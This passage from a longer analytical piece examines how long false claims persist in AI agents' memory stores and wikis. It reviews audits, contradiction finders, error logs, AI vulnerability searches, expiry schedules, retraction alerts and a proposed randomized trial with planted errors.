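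The share of flags that are correct also falls as the store improves. If reviewers fixed the 160 errors and no new ones arrived, a second audit with the same rates would flag 32 false claims and 498 true ones, so 6% of its flags would be correct.

Running the 650 flags from the first audit through a second check with the same rates would leave 128 correct flags and about 25 wrong ones. That is accurate enough for automatic edits to help, but the overall catch rate would fall from 80% to 64%. The second check works only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

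### Looking for contradictions

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) provides real figures for such an audit. The paper's system, CLAIRE, takes one fact at a time and searches the rest of Wikipedia for anything that contradicts it. For example, one page says a French nobleman received a title in 1515, while a table elsewhere gives the year as 1492.

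In a random sample of 700 facts, CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them (52%). Its flags would probably fail the test for automatic edits. That accuracy would barely pass, but a contradiction shows that one of two statements is false without showing which, so an agent that always changed the flagged statement would sometimes change the true one.

CLAIRE works better as an aid to people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes in another without it, in random order, when they could use search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. The researchers had picked articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so editors would find fewer on ordinary pages. Eight people are also too few to estimate the gain precisely, and the study didn't measure how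 many inconsistencies the editors corrected.

If detection lag depended only on the rate at which editors find inconsistencies, a 64.7% higher rate would cut the lag by about 39%. But a contradiction finder can't help with a false claim that every page repeats.

### Learning from past errors

The LLM-Wiki system by Ming, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval as Reasoning*, turns source documents into linked wiki pages and keeps a record of its mistakes, called the Error Book. It works in five steps:

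1. After each batch of documents, programs check the new pages for broken links and similar faults. A language model compares claims with their sources and with related pages.
2. The system traces each error to a cause, such as generalizing too far from one passage.
3. It writes a rule against that cause, for example to add a detail about a person only if the cited source supports it.
4. It includes all open rules in the instructions for later batches.
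5. Every 10 batches, it checks the affected pages again and closes the entry if the error has gone.

The system also repairs existing pages. Programs fix broken links after every batch, and a language model periodically repairs unsupported or contradictory claims.

Removing the Error Book lowered the F1 score for answering questions from the wiki by 3.4 to 4.0 percentage points on three sets of 500 questions. This took away the rules and the repairs together, so the result can't show whether preventing errors or repairing them mattered more. Unsupported and contradictory claims made up 8% to 20% of the recorded errors, and most of the others concerned links and references. Much of the gain may therefore come from making pages easier to find.

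The source documents never changed during the test, and Ming and colleagues leave the handling of outdated facts to future work. The system includes only open rules in its instructions, so a mistake could return after its entry closes. Rules may therefore need to remain in the instructions after the errors that prompted them are gone.

An Error Book could also measure dwell time. Each entry already records whether an error is open or closed, so the owner would only need to add the date the error entered the store and the date it left. With a recheck every 10 batches, the second date would be uncertain by up to 10 batches.

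### Using AI to search for old flaws

AI can also find errors that have survived years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes researchers using Claude Mythos Preview to find a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The flaw was in the mathematics rather than the code, so the claims about HAWK's strength had been wrong from the start. It affected no production systems. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, reports that the attack halved HAWK's key strength, took 60 hours of work and cost about $100,000.

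Few claims justify that cost, but the same model also searches ordinary code. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the results for 281 open-source projects as of May 22, 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 |
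| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
| Fixed in the project's main code | 97 |

Maintainers had fixed about 6% of the reported flaws. This shows that work had piled up at the repair stage, but not how long repairs take, because many reports may have been recent. The search shortened detection lag far more than anyone could shorten repair lag. The firms confirmed 90.8% of the reviewed findings, but the confirmed count overstates the number of separate flaws because it includes duplicates, according to the glossary on a dashboard by Anthropic (2026).

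If a search produces 1,000 findings a month and reviewers can handle 100, then after a year 10,800 findings are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait nine years. The owner should then put more effort into reviewing and fixing, starting with the errors that agents read most often.

### Expiry dates and checks before use

After a claim's expiry date, agents should stop relying on it until someone has checked it again. If every claim expires after 90 days and the check is reliable, no claim can mislead an agent for more than 90 days after it becomes false. But true claims expire too, so a store of 10,000 claims would need about 40,600 checks a year. If 2% of the claims become false each year, only about one check in 200 would find an error.

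Claims that change often should have shorter expiry periods. Suppose a claim becomes false at a rate of r per day, each day that it stands false costs h, and a check costs c. With a reliable check every T days, the average daily cost is roughly:

c/T + h × r × T/2

The first term is the cost of checking, and the second is the cost of errors that stand for an average of T/2 days. The total is lowest when:

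T = √(2c / (h × r))

If a check costs 10 cents and each day a false claim goes uncorrected costs $1, a claim with a 2% yearly chance of becoming false needs a check about every 60 days. A claim with a 50% yearly chance needs one about every 12 days. The second claim is 25 times as likely to become false in a year but needs only 5 times as many checks.

Rules based on use, like GitHub's 28-day limit, work differently, because a false fact that agents use every week would never expire.

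Agents can instead check a claim just before they rely on it. If the billing agent had made a test call before its run on day 50, it would have found the error then instead of on day 70. If it had also corrected the note, the dwell time would have been 10 days instead of 35, and no customer would have received a wrong invoice. Without that correction, the agent would have to catch the same error every month. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the agent saved its corrections, so they also helped in later tasks.

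Checks before use slow down every task, so they suit claims that an agent can test cheaply against the thing they describe.

### Reaching the copies

In the billing example, the line in AGENTS.md remained for 25 days after the developer deleted the note it came from. If the line had linked to the note, a program could have listed it for review on day 75.

An agent has to record the source of each note when it writes it, including notes that it only partly derived from an older one. When someone corrects a claim, a program can then follow these links forward and flag every note that depends on the claim. It shouldn't delete those notes automatically, because some may be true for other reasons. Copies that people made by hand will have no link, so the program should also search for passages with the same meaning.

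Cochrane, which publishes more than 9,500 reviews of medical evidence, now routinely checks them for retracted studies. According to Retraction Watch, the checks soon found dozens of reviews that relied on retracted work. On Wikipedia, RetractionBot flags citations of retracted papers, and Shi and colleagues linked these flags to faster repair.

Checks on cited sources need to continue after publication. A study covered by Retraction Watch found 401 US patents that cite retracted papers. In 114 cases the retraction came after the patent was granted, so only an alert that kept running could have caught it.

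The alert should also come from a database, not from a language model's own knowledge. Retraction Watch describes a test in which 21 chatbots had to pick out the retracted papers from a list of 132. The chatbots were unreliable and gave different answers to the same prompt.

A correct notice may change little if it appears only at the source. A study of 172 papers, all by one nutrition researcher, found that retractions and other warnings had no clear effect on how often later authors cited them. The result may not hold for other researchers' papers, but it supports sending the alert to each copy instead of waiting for readers to look up the original.

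### Which measures have shortened dwell time

Retraction alerts are the only measure above for which anyone has compared how long errors took to correct. That comparison was not an experiment, so RetractionBot may have flagged citations on pages that editors were already more likely to repair.

| Measure | What researchers measured | Evidence about dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and deletion by track record | Success on later tasks | None |
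| Claim-by-claim proposals | Coverage and support of revised articles | None |
| Machine-checked proofs | Properties proved and bugs found | Found some very old bugs, but without a comparison group |
| Error Book | Correct answers from the wiki | None |
| Contradiction finder | Inconsistencies found per hour | Suggests a shorter detection lag |
| AI search for old flaws | Flaws found, confirmed and fixed | Ended long detection lags, but most repairs were still to come |
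| Checks before use, with saved corrections | Success over four tasks | Corrections lasted, but only for a short test |
| Retraction alerts | Time until editors repaired a citation | Faster repair, but only as an association |

Repairing an agent's memory and its conversation together, as Xiao and colleagues did, helps only once someone has found the error.

### A trial that measures dwell time

Suppose an owner wants to know whether a monthly audit shortens dwell time in its coding agents' memories. The owner could copy the memories of many projects, along with the systems those agents work on, and randomly assign half of the copies to the audit. The other half would receive only the usual maintenance. Agents in both groups would do the same kinds of tasks.

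The owner should assign whole memories rather than single errors, because an auditor who finds one error may look for others nearby. In a wiki, the owner should assign groups of linked pages for the same reason.

They would then plant a few errors in each memory at random times. Some should be false from the start, and others should be true until the owner changes the copied system, as the billing team did. Some should also have a copy in a second store. The people and agents who maintain the memories must not know which claims are planted.

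To choose the size of the trial, suppose the owner expects 50% of errors to be standing after 90 days without the audit and hopes to cut that to 35%. If every error were independent, each group would need about 167 errors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Errors in the same memory tend to share the same fate, however, so the owner has to multiply that number by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of errors per memory and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.1, the two designs below are equally powerful.

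| Errors per memory | Memories per group | Errors per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47 | 235 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 |

The first design needs more copies but far fewer planted errors.

The owner should follow every error for the same period, for example 180 days, which allows six audits. A program would look for the planted claims in a daily copy of each memory. The main result would be the share of errors still standing at 90 days. The owner should also report the average number of days that errors stood during the 180 days, including any time after they came back. The analysis should keep every memory in its assigned group, even if some of its audits never ran.

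The trial must also count damage to true claims. Suppose the owner tracks 100 true claims in each of the 47 memories per group, or 4,700 per group. Over 90 days, maintenance makes 47 of these claims false in the audited group and 9 in the other, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. Suppose the audit also meets its goal of cutting standing errors from 50% to 35%. In a store with 200 false claims and 9,800 true ones, it would correct 30 more errors than usual maintenance but create about 79 more, so the store would end up with about 49 more false claims even though dwell time fell. True claims that maintainers delete need a separate count, because losing them makes the store less useful but adds no false claims.

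Throughout the trial, a monitor should confirm that the correction process is still running, since Grokipedia's stopped for about five months without an announcement. The monitor could plant one obvious error a day on a test page outside the trial and check whether it is corrected. Counting corrections isn't enough, because a count of zero could mean there was nothing to correct. If the process normally corrects 95% of the planted errors within a day, three misses in a row would happen by chance only once in 8,000 times, so they should set off an alarm. This test shows that the process is running, but not that it can find difficult errors.

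If the audit stops, the owner should record the dates and restart it, but keep the affected errors in the main analysis. A second analysis could leave out the stoppage to show how well the audit works when it runs. An effective audit that often stops may help the store less than a weaker one that runs every month.
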